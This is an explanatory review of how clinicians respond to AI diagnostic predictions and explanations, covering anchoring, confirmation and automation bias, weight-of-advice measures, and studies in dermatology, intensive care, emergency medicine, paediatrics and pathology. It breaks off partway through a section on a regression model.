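# How clinicians use AI explanations, and how explanations affect anchoring and confirmation bias

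## What the physician sees, and the two biases at issue

Clinical decision support systems are programs that help clinicians diagnose and treat patients. Older ones apply rules written by experts. Many newer ones use machine learning, which fits a statistical model to past records or images. The model then gives a diagnosis or a probability for a new patient. A large model can contain millions of parameters, and reading them does not reveal why a patient got a particular answer. Explainable AI (XAI) refers to techniques that attach reasons to the answer.

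The demand for explanations arises largely because physicians are responsible for the diagnosis, legally so in several countries, and may have to justify it to the patient or family. *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (Rosenbacke, 2025) describes a dispute among researchers over whether current explanations help with this. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that an explanation can mislead because it simplifies a model that already simplifies reality, and that randomised trials would give clinicians better grounds for relying on a system. Reddy replied in 2022 that physicians cannot account for a system's diagnoses without reasons, even if the system has good trial results.

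The effect of an AI explanation depends largely on how physicians use it. It might help them catch a wrong answer, but it might also make a wrong answer easier to accept, most likely through anchoring and confirmation bias, two long-known errors of clinical reasoning.

### An invented patient and four kinds of output

In an invented case, a 76-year-old woman comes to the emergency department with acute breathlessness, a fever and swollen ankles. A blood test shows a raised level of BNP (B-type natriuretic peptide), a hormone the heart releases when its walls stretch. Physicians commonly order this test to see whether heart failure has got worse. In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly and fluid collects in the lungs and legs. The other obvious possibility is pneumonia, a lung infection. The diagnosis affects treatment immediately, because drugs that drain fluid do nothing for an infection.

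The hospital has a two-way model, which chooses between two diagnoses. It gives heart failure a probability of 0.78 and pneumonia 0.22. The threshold is 0.5, so the screen shows "heart failure".

That is wrong, because she has pneumonia. Her BNP is always high, even when she feels well, but the model had only today's value. A physician can discover this in a minute by opening her old laboratory results. The two-way design also cannot represent a patient with both illnesses, or with neither, because the two probabilities must sum to one.

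The prediction is the diagnosis or probability the model gives. Here it is "heart failure, 0.78", meaning the model estimates a 78% probability that the patient has heart failure.

A feature attribution scores each input by how far it pushed the prediction up or down. For this patient, the BNP would probably have the largest score towards heart failure. The ankles would also push the prediction towards heart failure, and the fever would push it away. When the input is an image, the scores usually form a heatmap over it.

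A counterfactual rule describes a change in the data that would have changed the prediction. For example, if the BNP had been normal, the model would have predicted pneumonia.

A prototype is a stored typical case, or part of one, that the system compares with the patient. It shows the physician which known case the current one resembles, such as an earlier patient with swollen ankles and a high BNP who turned out to have heart failure.

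The explanations all describe the model and add no new evidence about this woman's lungs. They can still be useful, because a physician who knows her usual BNP and sees that the prediction depends on it has good reason to discount the prediction. But a physician who already leans towards heart failure may well take the BNP at the top of the list as support, since a high BNP is the textbook reason to suspect heart failure. Both physicians see the same display, and only experiments with physicians can establish which reaction is more common.

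### Anchoring

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the idea of anchoring in 1974. As Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023) summarise it in *If I Had All the Time in the World*, people estimate by starting from an initial value and adjusting it, typically by too little to correct the error in that value. *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* defines anchoring in terms of probability, as setting the estimate after new evidence inappropriately close to the earlier one. The word "inappropriately" is important because every diagnostician has to start from some estimate, and a good one should still have some influence after new evidence arrives.

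Martínez and Martínez (2026) stress in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* that even an irrelevant anchor, such as a random number, can shift people's estimates. They also point out that an anchor can help, as when a physician starts from the known frequency of a disease, which people otherwise tend to ignore.

In medicine, the anchor is often the clinician's own first impression. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* gives the example of a clinician who mistakes an aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery) for a heart attack and then cannot use conflicting findings to revise the diagnosis.

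The anchor can also come from someone else. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, studied a situation close to the invented case. They examined 108,019 visits to US Veterans Affairs emergency departments between 2011 and 2018, all by patients with known heart failure who came in short of breath. Before the physician saw the patient, a triage nurse wrote down the reason for the visit. That note mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of visits.

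After adjustment for clinical and demographic differences, physicians tested for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, in 8.8% of visits with the label and 13.4% of visits without it. When they tested patients with the label, they did so about 15 minutes later than for patients without it. They also diagnosed fewer embolisms in the emergency department when the label was present (0.08% against 0.23%). Within 30 days, however, the rates of diagnosed embolism were nearly the same, at 1.2% with the label and 1.1% without it, which suggests that the clots were already present during the visit and that physicians found them late.

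This evidence is observational, and nurses do not assign labels at random. Labelled patients had, on average, more severe heart failure and fewer of the recorded signs that point to a clot. The similar 30-day clot rates are the best evidence that a difference in risk does not explain the drop in testing, but they are not conclusive, because the confidence interval allows a true risk about a fifth lower in the labelled group. Even a difference that large would not account for all of the drop, which was about a third. Ly and colleagues also acknowledge that patients may have told both the nurse and the physician that their problem was heart failure, in which case the note only reflects what the patient said.

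### Confirmation bias

Martínez and Martínez describe confirmation bias as selectively searching for, interpreting and weighting evidence that supports an existing hypothesis, while neglecting evidence against it. Anchoring concerns how much weight the clinician gives the first piece of information, whereas confirmation bias concerns how the clinician handles all later information.

Suppose the physician treating the breathless woman has settled on heart failure. He orders a heart ultrasound but no sputum culture. He hears crackles at the base of the lungs, which occur in both diseases, and attributes them to fluid. He attributes the fever to a urinary infection. Each step is defensible alone, but together they leave him with nothing he would count as evidence for pneumonia. Her BNP and ankles are the kind of findings that can start this process. Experiments by Mamede and colleagues, which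 Martínez and Martínez cite, found that conspicuous features of one disease led clinicians to commit to it early and then look for supporting evidence instead of tests that would distinguish it from other possible diagnoses.

In practice the two biases overlap, and the literature uses the labels more loosely than the definitions allow. The triage study's title refers to anchoring, but physicians who saw the heart failure label also ordered more BNP tests (78.0% of visits against 71.1%). Martínez and Martínez treat this asymmetry, with more tests for the named disease and fewer for its rival, as direct evidence of confirmation bias. Bach and colleagues cite two feverish patients as victims of anchoring because physicians in the middle of the pandemic diagnosed COVID-19 and missed a tick-borne infection. The physicians had seen a great many COVID-19 patients, so the errors fit at least as well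 with availability bias, the tendency to overrate diagnoses that come easily to mind.

Zwaan and colleagues found in 2017 that even experts in diagnostic error frequently disagreed about which biases a case contained. In a survey that Bach and colleagues report, 88% of 41 medical residents reported anchoring in their own past errors. Given the disagreement among experts, this figure is good evidence that residents know the term but weaker evidence of how often anchoring occurs.

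### Two anchors, and automation bias

A physician who uses an AI system can anchor on their own first impression or on the AI's answer. These anchors often have opposite effects. A physician who anchors on a first impression of pneumonia will give the AI's prediction too little weight, while one who anchors on the "0.78" will give it too much. A claim that the AI reduced anchoring can therefore be true of one anchor when the other has replaced it. Which anchor comes first depends on the design of the system. In a human-first design, the clinician records a judgement before seeing the AI's output. In an AI-first design, the clinician sees the output from the start.

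An AI prediction such as "Heart failure, 0.78" can trigger both anchoring and confirmation bias. The number can pull the physician's estimate towards it, and the name of the disease can prompt a search for evidence of that disease. A neutral anchor would not suggest a diagnosis. For this, Martínez and Martínez suggest telling a physician "you are the 47th patient today".

Automation bias is a third error, which researchers often treat as part of the other two. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), which also measured anchoring on AI estimates in pathologists, describes it as a tendency to treat automated suggestions as infallible and to trust them instead of actively searching for information. It shows up as errors of omission, where the clinician misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, where the clinician adopts a wrong output.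 Researchers usually measure it more narrowly, by counting the cases in which a clinician abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice. This happened in 6% to 11% of cases in the medical studies covered by Goddard and colleagues' 2012 review.

Rosbach and colleagues regard anchoring on a machine's output as one facet of automation bias. There are good reasons to keep the terms distinct, though. Automation bias, on the measure just given, requires both a machine and an error, but a physician can anchor on a personal hunch without a machine, or rely too heavily on AI advice that happens to be right. Overreliance is broader than automation bias because it covers every acceptance of wrong AI advice, including by clinicians who were wrong before they saw it.

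### Weight of advice

None of this makes it an error to change one's mind. If a system is good, a physician ought to move towards it, and the difficulty is telling sensible movement from bias. The most common yardstick is the weight of advice, which Harvey and Fischer introduced in 1997:

weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement)

Suppose the physician first puts the probability of heart failure at 30%, sees the AI's estimate of 78%, and revises hers to 60%. She has moved 30 of the 48 points between her first estimate and the AI's, so her weight of advice is 30/48 = 0.63. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. A negative value means she moved away from the AI's estimate, and a value above 1 means she moved past it.

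It is tempting to read 0.63 as a finding of anchoring. It is not one by itself. As Rosbach and colleagues note, a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. The reason is ordinary statistics. If two estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the combination with the smallest expected squared error gives the advice this weight:

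best weight on advice = V(physician) / (V(physician) + V(AI))

where V is the variance of each party's errors. Equal variances give 0.5. If the AI's variance is half the physician's, the best weight is two thirds, and 0.63 is then slightly too cautious. People mostly err on that side: Soll and Larrick found in 2009 that they move only about 30% of the way towards advice on average. General practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI system, in a 2022 study by Pálfi and colleagues, had a mean weight of about 0.54. Rosbach and colleagues take that as a sign of moderate anchoring, but on their own benchmark it is also close to what a sensible person would do.

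The invented case violates the assumptions behind the benchmark. The physician's and the model's estimates both use the same BNP, so their errors are not independent, and moving towards the model can mean counting the BNP twice. The physician can also learn that this patient's BNP is always high, which is information unavailable to the model. A weight of 0.63 on the model's advice is too high here, and it moves her estimate across 50%, from the right diagnosis to the wrong one. If the patient did have heart failure, the same weight would have prevented a mistake. A weight would suggest bias if it stayed the same whether the advice was good or bad, or if it remained high when the physician had information that ought to lower it.

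The measure is also unstable when the first judgement lies close to the advice, because the small denominator turns small changes into large scores. A physician who starts at 75%, sees 78% and ends at 69% scores −2. Many researchers clip such values to the range from 0 to 1, which can hide how strong the effect was. Others divide the size of the movement by the sum of that movement and the remaining distance to the advice, which always gives a value between 0 and 1. For the physician who went from 30% to 60%, this version gives the same 0.63, but it ignores direction. If she had gone from 30% down to 20%, the original formula would give −0.21, while the bounded version would give 0.15, which looks like mild acceptance even though she moved away from the advice.

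The weight of advice is undefined when the physician's first judgement exactly equals the AI's advice, because the formula divides by zero. This gap is a problem because confirmation bias can have the most influence when physician and AI agree.

### When the physician, the AI or both are wrong

Rosenbacke's classification of errors builds on a two-by-two table by Jussupow and colleagues (2021), who crossed whether the physician's own diagnosis is right with whether the AI's is. They called agreement between the two "confirmation" and disagreement "disconfirmation". Rosenbacke gave the errors separate names. In a true conflict error, the physician is wrong and keeps the diagnosis even though the AI is right. In a false conflict error, the physician is right but changes the diagnosis to follow a wrong AI. In a false confirmation error, both are wrong, and the physician proceeds with what seems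 to be a supporting second opinion.

Two of these errors can occur with the breathless woman. If her physician first diagnoses pneumonia and then switches to the AI's prediction of heart failure, that is a false conflict error, and it also counts as automation bias on the usual measure. If the physician first diagnoses heart failure, the AI's prediction matches and she gets the wrong drugs without anyone noticing, which is false confirmation. A true conflict error can occur only with a patient for whom the model is right.

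Rosenbacke, Melhus and Stuckler applied these names to a study in which 109 clinicians distinguished melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles, first alone and later with an AI system that gave explanations. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, objected that one cannot judge errors without also counting correct decisions. They added a fourth error, in which the physician and the AI are both right but the physician switches anyway, and published the full count.

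| Physician's first diagnosis | AI's prediction | Physician keeps the first diagnosis | Physician changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Correct: 795 | True confirmation error: 58 |
| Wrong | Right | True conflict error: 160 | Correct: 199 |
| Right | Wrong | Correct: 82 | False conflict error: 64 |
| Wrong | Wrong | False confirmation error: 131 | Correct: 19 |

Clinicians' wrong diagnoses fell from 509 before the AI's advice to 413 after it. False confirmation accounts for nearly a third of the remaining errors. False conflict errors are 4% of all decisions, but they can only happen when the physician is right and the AI is wrong. In that situation, physicians gave up the right answer 44% of the time. They switched 55% of the time when the AI was right and they were wrong, so they were only slightly able to tell good advice from bad.

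Some of the switching has nothing to do with advice, because the clinicians judged the same lesions again after at least two weeks and people are not perfectly consistent over that time. Physicians who were right, and whom the AI supported, still changed to the wrong answer 7% of the time. These 58 "true confirmation errors" give a rough idea of the inconsistency. Wies and colleagues suggest that unrealistic explanations may have put the physicians off, though ordinary inconsistency would produce the same result. Either way, 44% is far above 7%.

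False confirmation is harder to interpret because the term describes an outcome, and confirmation bias is one possible explanation of it. When the physician and the AI were both wrong, physicians kept their diagnosis in 131 of 150 cases. That count includes any physicians who would have stayed wrong without the AI. To show that the AI's agreement was the cause, one has to compare these physicians with others who took a second look at the same lesions without advice.

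It has practical consequences whatever the cause. Kempt and Nagel proposed in 2022 that an AI could serve as a second opinion, with a further human opinion required only when physician and AI disagree. Jongsma and Sand replied that agreement needs just as much checking, since both can be wrong. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *AI and XAI second opinion*, argue that the whole debate depends on how common false confirmation is, because these errors are so hard to detect. They have a point, because Kempt and Nagel's rule would require another human opinion in the breathless woman's case if her physician suspected pneumonia, but not if the physician had missed it.

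The table also assumes more certainty than physicians usually have. Rosenbacke concedes that it has no category for "maybe", that the true diagnosis is not always known, and that patients with several diseases at once fit it badly. For example, it is not rare for an elderly patient to have both a chest infection and heart failure, in which case both answers would be half right.

### Why the first diagnosis has to be on record

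To fill in that table, a researcher must know what the physician thought before the AI's output appeared. Studies of confirmation bias in general also need the person's initial diagnosis, because without it a researcher cannot show that the person favoured evidence supporting it.

Martínez and Martínez make this argument about an experiment without AI. Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues found in 2025 that physicians' diagnoses shifted when the patient in a written case suggested a serious disease, and they attributed the shift to anchoring. Martínez and Martínez accept that the diagnoses shifted but question whether anchoring was the cause, because nobody had asked the physicians what they suspected beforehand. The suggestion may have moved their initial judgement (anchoring) or given them a hypothesis for which they then collected support (confirmation bias), and the final diagnoses would look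 the same in either case.

The same problem arises when the suggestion comes from an AI instead of the patient. Suppose an AI-first study finds that most physicians who saw "heart failure, 0.78" diagnosed heart failure. Some may have anchored on the number. Some may have already suspected heart failure and taken the prediction as confirmation, and others may have weighed the prediction sensibly and still been wrong. A control group that sees no AI can show that the prediction changed the average answer, but not which of these explanations applies to each physician.

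Martínez and Martínez propose experiments that independently vary whether the cue is neutral or names a disease and whether physicians state their hypotheses before or after they get it. They also want researchers to observe how physicians search for evidence, because recording the first diagnosis is necessary but not enough. A physician who writes "heart failure" at both the start and the end may still have tested the idea thoroughly. Researchers can look for signs of this in the tests the physician orders, the questions he or she asks next, and what he or she says while thinking aloud, a method that Rosenbacke used with eleven physicians.

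A physician who has written down a diagnosis may defend it more stubbornly than one who only had it in mind. Rosenbacke lists this commitment bias among the main sources of error when physicians work with AI. By asking for a written diagnosis, a human-first study may therefore strengthen the anchor it is meant to measure.

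## What clinicians look at first, and why

A physician using an AI system might read the prediction and stop there, or go on to the feature scores, the counterfactual rule or the similar case. What she reads first could affect both anchoring and confirmation bias, because it may anchor her estimate and shape what she looks for afterwards.

A researcher could find out where physicians usually start by hiding all four outputs on a screen, letting physicians open any of them in any order, and logging the first choice. Three studies that watched clinicians closely used other designs. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) showed the AI's advice and four explanations at once. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) presented three explanations one at a time in random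 order. *Heuristics and Errors in XAI-Augmented Clinical Decision-Making* (Rosenbacke, 2024) always gave the prediction before the explanation.

These studies show how much clinicians looked at each output, which advice they accepted and what reasons they gave, but not which output a physician would open first if free to choose. Ratings don't show this either, because a clinician may like feature scores best but still read the prediction first.

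### Attention to unsafe advice

Nagendran and colleagues put eye-tracking glasses on 19 intensive-care physicians in a hospital simulation suite. Each physician assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They examined a mannequin, read its chart and monitor, and told a nurse (played by an experimenter) how much fluid and noradrenaline to give over the next hour. Noradrenaline raises blood pressure, and serious dosing errors can kill. A large screen beside the bed then displayed an AI recommendation with its explanations, and the physician confirmed or changed the prescription.

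The AI system was fictitious. The researchers wrote safe recommendations for four of each physician's patients and unsafe ones, with extreme overdoses or underdoses, for the other two. One explanation described how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, and another gave the predicted change in short-term mortality. A third ranked the five most important inputs, a form of feature attribution, and a fourth showed three past cases. These cases resembled prototypes, but they were presented as the ones that most influenced the system's training rather than the ones most like the patient.

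Physicians looked at the AI screen more when its advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 and 75, a difference that could be due to chance. Nagendran and colleagues attribute the extra attention almost entirely to the recommendation itself. That may be slightly overstated, because if 94 and 75 are averages per explanation, as they seem to be, the four explanations together account for 76 of the 258 extra fixations. The researchers also calculated afterwards that 19 physicians were too few to detect a difference of this kind.

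There was no clear sign that physicians studied the explanations harder when the advice was bad. One would expect them to if, as a common argument for explanations holds, physicians reject bad advice because they read the explanation and notice something wrong with it. They still resisted much of the unsafe advice on noradrenaline. Their final doses were on average 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute away from the unsafe recommendations, compared with 0.04 for safe ones. For fluid, the distances were similar, at 155 and 171 ml per hour. The physicians had already examined the patient and chosen a dose, so they could probably recognise an extreme recommendation without help.

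The explanations also gave physicians little help in spotting the unsafe dose. For each patient, the researchers used the same explanations with the safe and the unsafe dose to keep explanation quality constant, so nothing in them was written to expose the unsafe one. An explanation that made the error obvious might have drawn more attention, but this experiment could not test that.

Gaze is also hard to interpret. Given the space each item took up in their view, physicians looked at the past cases about 6.1 times as much as chance would predict, and at the list of important inputs 3.3 times as much. They rated the usefulness of the past cases at only 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with an average of 3.2 for the explanations overall. The past cases contained more text, which may be why physicians looked at them longer. The number of fixations did not correlate with rated usefulness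 for any of the four explanations.

Physicians also blinked about twice as often when looking at the AI displays as when looking at the patient, monitor and chart (23.7 versus 12.0 blinks a minute). People usually blink less when they concentrate, so the physicians may have read the AI's output less intently than the clinical evidence.

### How long an explanation takes to read

Bergomi and colleagues recruited ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, five from infectious diseases and five from emergency medicine. Each reviewed ten real patients who had come to that hospital's emergency department with COVID-19. For each patient, they first saw a table of the patient's data, then a prediction of "hospital" or "home" with three explanations.

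One explanation was a bar chart from SHAP, a widely used feature attribution method, with bars showing how each feature pushed the prediction towards hospital or home. Another came from AraucanaXAI, which builds a small decision tree around the patient that the clinician follows through a series of cut-offs to the prediction. The tree is related to a counterfactual rule, but the clinician has to work out which change would have led to the other branch. The last was a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the variables depend on each other, with probabilities attached.

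Two of the clinicians thought aloud while they worked, which let the researchers time them. Both spent an average of about 17 seconds on a SHAP chart, over 30 seconds on an AraucanaXAI tree, and 20 to 30 seconds on the network. The difference between SHAP and the others was statistically significant for only one of the two clinicians, and the times include talking.

A thesis by Orlowska, one of the co-authors, quotes the recordings, which show that some of the delay came from how the explanations were drawn. The tree treated "difficulty breathing", which is either present or absent, as a number and tested whether it was less than 0.5. One clinician read this aloud and could not make sense of it. The other complained that the network's lines had no arrows to follow.

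Clinicians did not always accept the explanations they could read quickly. The same clinician who disliked the network called one SHAP chart absolutely intuitive and then rejected it, because "it drags everything to one side in a way too striking". For another patient, this clinician wanted the tree to include the X-ray findings, having relied on them when reasoning about the case. A quick explanation probably has an advantage in a busy emergency department, but the Pavia clinicians answered the survey whenever it suited them, so their times are best read as a measure of effort.

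### What happened to wrong predictions

Half of the predictions shown to clinicians in Pavia were wrong. The clinicians knew that some would be, but they still agreed with 86% of all predictions. Orlowska's breakdown of the disagreements shows that they accepted 39 of the 50 wrong predictions (78%) and 47 of the 50 right ones (94%). They rejected only three of the 24 wrong recommendations to admit a patient, but eight of the 26 wrong recommendations to send one home, possibly because an unnecessary admission seemed the safer mistake.

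The 39 acceptances count as overreliance, but it is unclear how many were automation bias, because Bergomi and colleagues did not record a first diagnosis. The study also had no group without AI advice or without explanations, so it cannot show that the explanations caused the high rate of agreement.

Two features of the design probably raised that rate. First, each clinician saw the five correct predictions before any wrong ones, so the system had a perfect record when the errors began. The researchers chose this order because they did not want early mistakes to turn people against the system. Second, the study counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic. A sensible clinician might disagree with the hospital's decision about a borderline patient, and the think-aloud sessions suggest that many of the wrongly predicted cases were borderline.

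More time did not lead to more rejections. One of the two clinicians who thought aloud spent longer on the patients' data once the wrong predictions began, and the other spent longer on the explanations of the first wrong prediction. Each still agreed with nine predictions out of ten. In the intensive-care simulation, physicians also looked longer when the advice was unsafe, and they did stay away from the dangerous noradrenaline doses. But they had already stated a dose, and the bad advice was extreme, which made it much easier to recognise as an error than a doubtful admission.

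More experienced clinicians tended to agree with the AI's predictions more often, especially among the infectious disease specialists. The three clinicians who reported some familiarity with AI agreed with 70% to 80% of predictions, while the two who had expressed scepticism about it each agreed with 90%. With ten participants, these patterns are little more than anecdotes, but they suggest that being sceptical of AI does not necessarily make clinicians careful when they use it.

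### Agreement and doubt

Rosenbacke did record what physicians thought before they saw the AI's prediction. Eleven physicians from three Swedish hospitals judged whether each of ten infants would develop recurrent ear infections, based on seven risk factors such as heredity, breastfeeding and number of siblings. They first gave their own diagnosis, then saw the AI's prediction and could change their answer. They then saw how much weight the AI gave each risk factor and could change it again. This produced three decisions for each of 110 physician-patient pairs, or 330 in all. The AI was right about six of the ten infants, but Rosenbacke told the physicians only that the algorithm had passed validation under national guidelines.

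The counts below come from Rosenbacke's thesis, which lists every decision. The last column excludes diagnoses that the physician had already changed after seeing the prediction.

| First diagnosis and AI's prediction | Cases | Changed after the prediction | Changed after the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 35 | 0 of 35 | 1 of 35 |
| Physician wrong, AI right | 31 | 9 of 31 | 9 of 22 |
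| Physician right, AI wrong | 20 | 6 of 20 | 4 of 14 |
| Both wrong | 24 | 0 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

When the AI agreed with them, physicians almost never reconsidered. They could not tell whether the shared answer was correct, and they held on to shared errors about as firmly as to shared correct answers. One physician explained, "I don't change where I'm already correct", but knew only that the AI had given the same answer.

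Rosenbacke considers this consistent with confirmation bias but acknowledges that proving it would take an experiment designed for that purpose. The physicians accepted the agreement passively, and nobody saw them distort evidence or search selectively for support. They had few opportunities to search, since the task supplied only seven risk factors. The study also had no comparison group without AI advice, so its counts show that false confirmation was common but not why.

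They also support a lower figure than Rosenbacke's. The thesis attributes about two thirds of all errors to false confirmation, but 47 of the 110 final diagnoses were wrong, and 23 of those, just under half, were false confirmations. The share reaches two thirds only if we leave out the infants the AI was right about (23 of 33 errors).

When the AI disagreed, the physicians' own doubts seem to have mattered most. Several said they changed the diagnoses they had been unsure about, which one described as guesses, and kept the others. Rosenbacke calls this ambiguity aversion, a preference for known risks over unknown ones, and sees commitment bias in physicians who stuck to an incorrect first diagnosis. Following advice when in doubt can be reasonable, but after seeing the prediction, the physicians switched about as often when the AI was wrong (30% of disagreements) as when it was right (29%).

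After the explanation, the corresponding figures were 41% and 29%. This might mean the risk-factor weights helped the physicians tell good advice from bad, but with only 22 and 14 cases, the difference could easily be due to chance. Correct diagnoses rose from 55 to 58 after the predictions and to 63 after the explanations. If the physicians had copied the AI every time, they would have made 66 correct diagnoses.

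All eleven physicians said they trusted the AI more with an explanation than without one. Rosenbacke describes a "mere exposure effect", in which the presence of an explanation can raise trust even if the physician doesn't use it. (Psychologists usually use the term for a liking that grows with repeated encounters.) One physician compared an algorithm that gives no reasons to a quack who won't reveal what a remedy is based on. Another admitted that the explanation improved trust, "but I still do not use it". Nagendran and colleagues cite a consistent result from an experiment with non-clinicians, in which advice had more influence when it came with an explanation, but the quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference. Rosenbacke's evidence for the effect is mostly what physicians said, and one of them would trust an explanation only if it was understandable and in line with evidence-based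 medicine.

Physicians also judged the explanation by their own beliefs. Rosenbacke asked them at the start to rank the seven risk factors, so they could compare their ranking with the AI's. One was pleased that the top two matched and said this made the AI more credible. A match is weak evidence, though, because both rankings can be wrong in the same way. Personal experience influenced some of the physicians' beliefs. A physician with ear trouble in the family ranked heredity high, while another, whose child had ear problems with no family history of them, thought the AI gave heredity too much weight. Rosenbacke classifies both as examples of availability bias.

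At least one physician took a medical lesson from the explanation. This physician changed one diagnosis after seeing the predictions but six after seeing the weights, three for the better and three for the worse. One of the changes for the worse went against a correct AI prediction, apparently because the physician had learned which factor was supposed to matter and applied it independently.

### What clinicians say they prefer

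The clinicians in Pavia rated SHAP highest, both for being easy to understand and for helping them decide. When asked which explanation best suited each patient, the infectious disease specialists chose SHAP 72% of the time, while the emergency physicians chose SHAP for 44% of patients and AraucanaXAI for 36%. The emergency physician who thought aloud liked the trees because they resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors already use. Preferences also varied between individuals. Bergomi and colleagues had two clinicians rate each patient's explanations, and no pair reached even moderate agreement.

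*Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) reports similar results from interviews with 11 Dutch clinicians, each lasting about half an hour. The clinicians were shown a simple worked example of feature importance scores, counterfactual explanations and a model made of explicit rules. Most preferred the feature scores, which they could take in at a glance. Counterfactuals took longer to understand but offered more insight, because they showed the effect of a change. The clinicians also objected to particular counterfactuals and to long sets of rules. Some distrusted the feature scores because they seemed too simple for a complex medical decision.

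Similar cases did not feature in those interviews, but they did in a 2019 study by Tonekaboni and colleagues, which Röber and colleagues summarise. The ten clinicians in that study valued feature scores for directing them to relevant facts about the patient, but found examples less helpful because so much depends on what counts as similar. The intensive-care physicians also gave past cases a low rating, yet they had looked at them more, relative to their size, than at any other explanation, so it is risky to infer behaviour from opinion.

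About half of the Dutch clinicians asked, without prompting, for information on how the model had been trained and tested, which none of the explanations provides. Others wanted to see how certain each prediction was. A screen that shows only the prediction and its explanations might therefore leave out what some physicians most want to check.

Familiarity may explain part of the preference for feature scores. Two of the Dutch interviewees already knew the method and acknowledged that this might have biased them. Three of the eight who discussed trust said that trust comes automatically once a device has been tested and approved, as with laboratory equipment, which physicians use without knowing exactly how it works. If AI tools follow the same path, physicians may study the explanations at first and later go straight to the prediction. This is a guess, because the interviewees had very little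 AI in their daily work, and the studies by Nagendran, Bergomi and Rosenbacke each tested physicians in a single session, too short to see a habit form.

Röber and colleagues also worry that a simple explanation could encourage confirmation bias when it matches what the clinician expected. Their interviews did not test this, but Rosenbacke's physician who was pleased by the matching risk factors illustrates their concern.

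### Two routes through the invented case

The case of the breathless woman with pneumonia shows two routes by which anchoring and confirmation bias could enter. What follows is reasoning, not an experimental result.

If her physician looks at the prediction first, they read "heart failure, 0.78" before forming a view and could anchor on the 78% immediately. The physician then opens the feature attribution and finds BNP at the top. With heart failure already in mind, they may see this as a good reason for the prediction and stop looking after a few seconds. Confirmation bias would then consist of treating the BNP as support and overlooking the fever, which appears on the same chart with a score against heart failure.

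The counterfactual rule about a normal BNP could have either effect. A physician leaning towards heart failure may think, "But it isn't normal", and feel reassured. Another may notice that the diagnosis depends on a single blood test and check the patient's old results. The prototype could reassure the first physician in much the same way, especially if nobody asks whether that earlier patient had a fever.

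On the evidence-first route, the physician starts with the patient's history, chest examination and laboratory record. Starting with the AI's explanations instead would reveal its prediction. A chart showing that BNP pushed the prediction towards heart failure reveals which diagnosis the model favours, and so does a rule describing what would have changed the diagnosis to pneumonia.

This route keeps the AI's number from becoming the first anchor, but the physician's own impression can become the anchor instead. If she suspects pneumonia, the prediction contradicts her, and she may search the explanation for a flaw. If she knows that this patient's BNP is always high, she has found a real flaw. Otherwise, she might dismiss the model simply because it disagrees with her. She would then be right about this patient but wrong about the next one whose BNP has truly risen.

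Now suppose she suspects heart failure and puts it at 70%. The model's 78% seems to confirm it. If she treated the model as an independent second opinion that had started from even odds, she could multiply the odds:

(0.70 / 0.30) × (0.78 / 0.22) ≈ 8.3, or a probability of about 89%

But that would count the same BNP, ankles and fever twice, so she should stay close to 70%. An estimate of 89% is higher than either her own or the model's, and it gives her less reason to open the old laboratory results that would show her the mistake. If she behaves like Rosenbacke's physicians, she will keep her diagnosis whether or not she reads the explanation.

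## The prediction as an anchor, and who judges first

An AI prediction can change a physician's judgement even without an explanation. The size of the effect probably depends on when the physician sees the prediction. A physician who sees it before writing down a diagnosis may never form an independent opinion to compare with it.

### Pathologists and the AI's number

Rosbach and colleagues measured how much an AI's estimate influences people who make such estimates professionally. Their 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one non-physician who works with pathology samples. More than half had over 15 years' experience. Each participant estimated the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in each of 20 images of stained tissue. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can give a false negative if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Pathologists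 usually estimate it by eye because counting takes too long, and they often disagree.

The participants first assessed all 20 images alone. At least two weeks later, they assessed the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system that the researchers had trained on one set of breast cancer images. The study images came from three sets, including one of bowel cancer, so the AI did well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The screen also marked the cells the AI had detected and showed prototypes, so the results reflect the effect of the whole display, not just the estimate.

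The AI reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing requires 25% tumour cells. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, experts crossed that threshold to agree with the AI, correcting a mistake 29 times and giving up a correct judgement 38 times. On this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good, even though it brought the estimates closer to the true values overall.

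Those 38 cases make up the 7% rate of automation bias that Rosbach and colleagues report. The rate looks low partly because it is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert was wrong from the start. In neither situation can bad advice overturn a correct judgement. The rate must have been higher among the estimates where this could happen, as it was in the melanoma study that Wies and colleagues tallied.

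Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent. There were 19 in 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 in 280 without it. The errors were larger with the countdown, averaging 27.8 points from the truth compared with 19.4 without it, but the researchers had too few cases to test that difference properly.

### What the averaging model measures

The weight of advice describes one judgement at a time. Rearranging its formula gives the final estimate as a weighted average of the first estimate and the advice, and a regression can then estimate the weights from all the judgements together. Rosbach and colleagues fitted this model:

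final estimate = constant + b₁ × first estimate + b₂ × AI's estimate + personal offset + error

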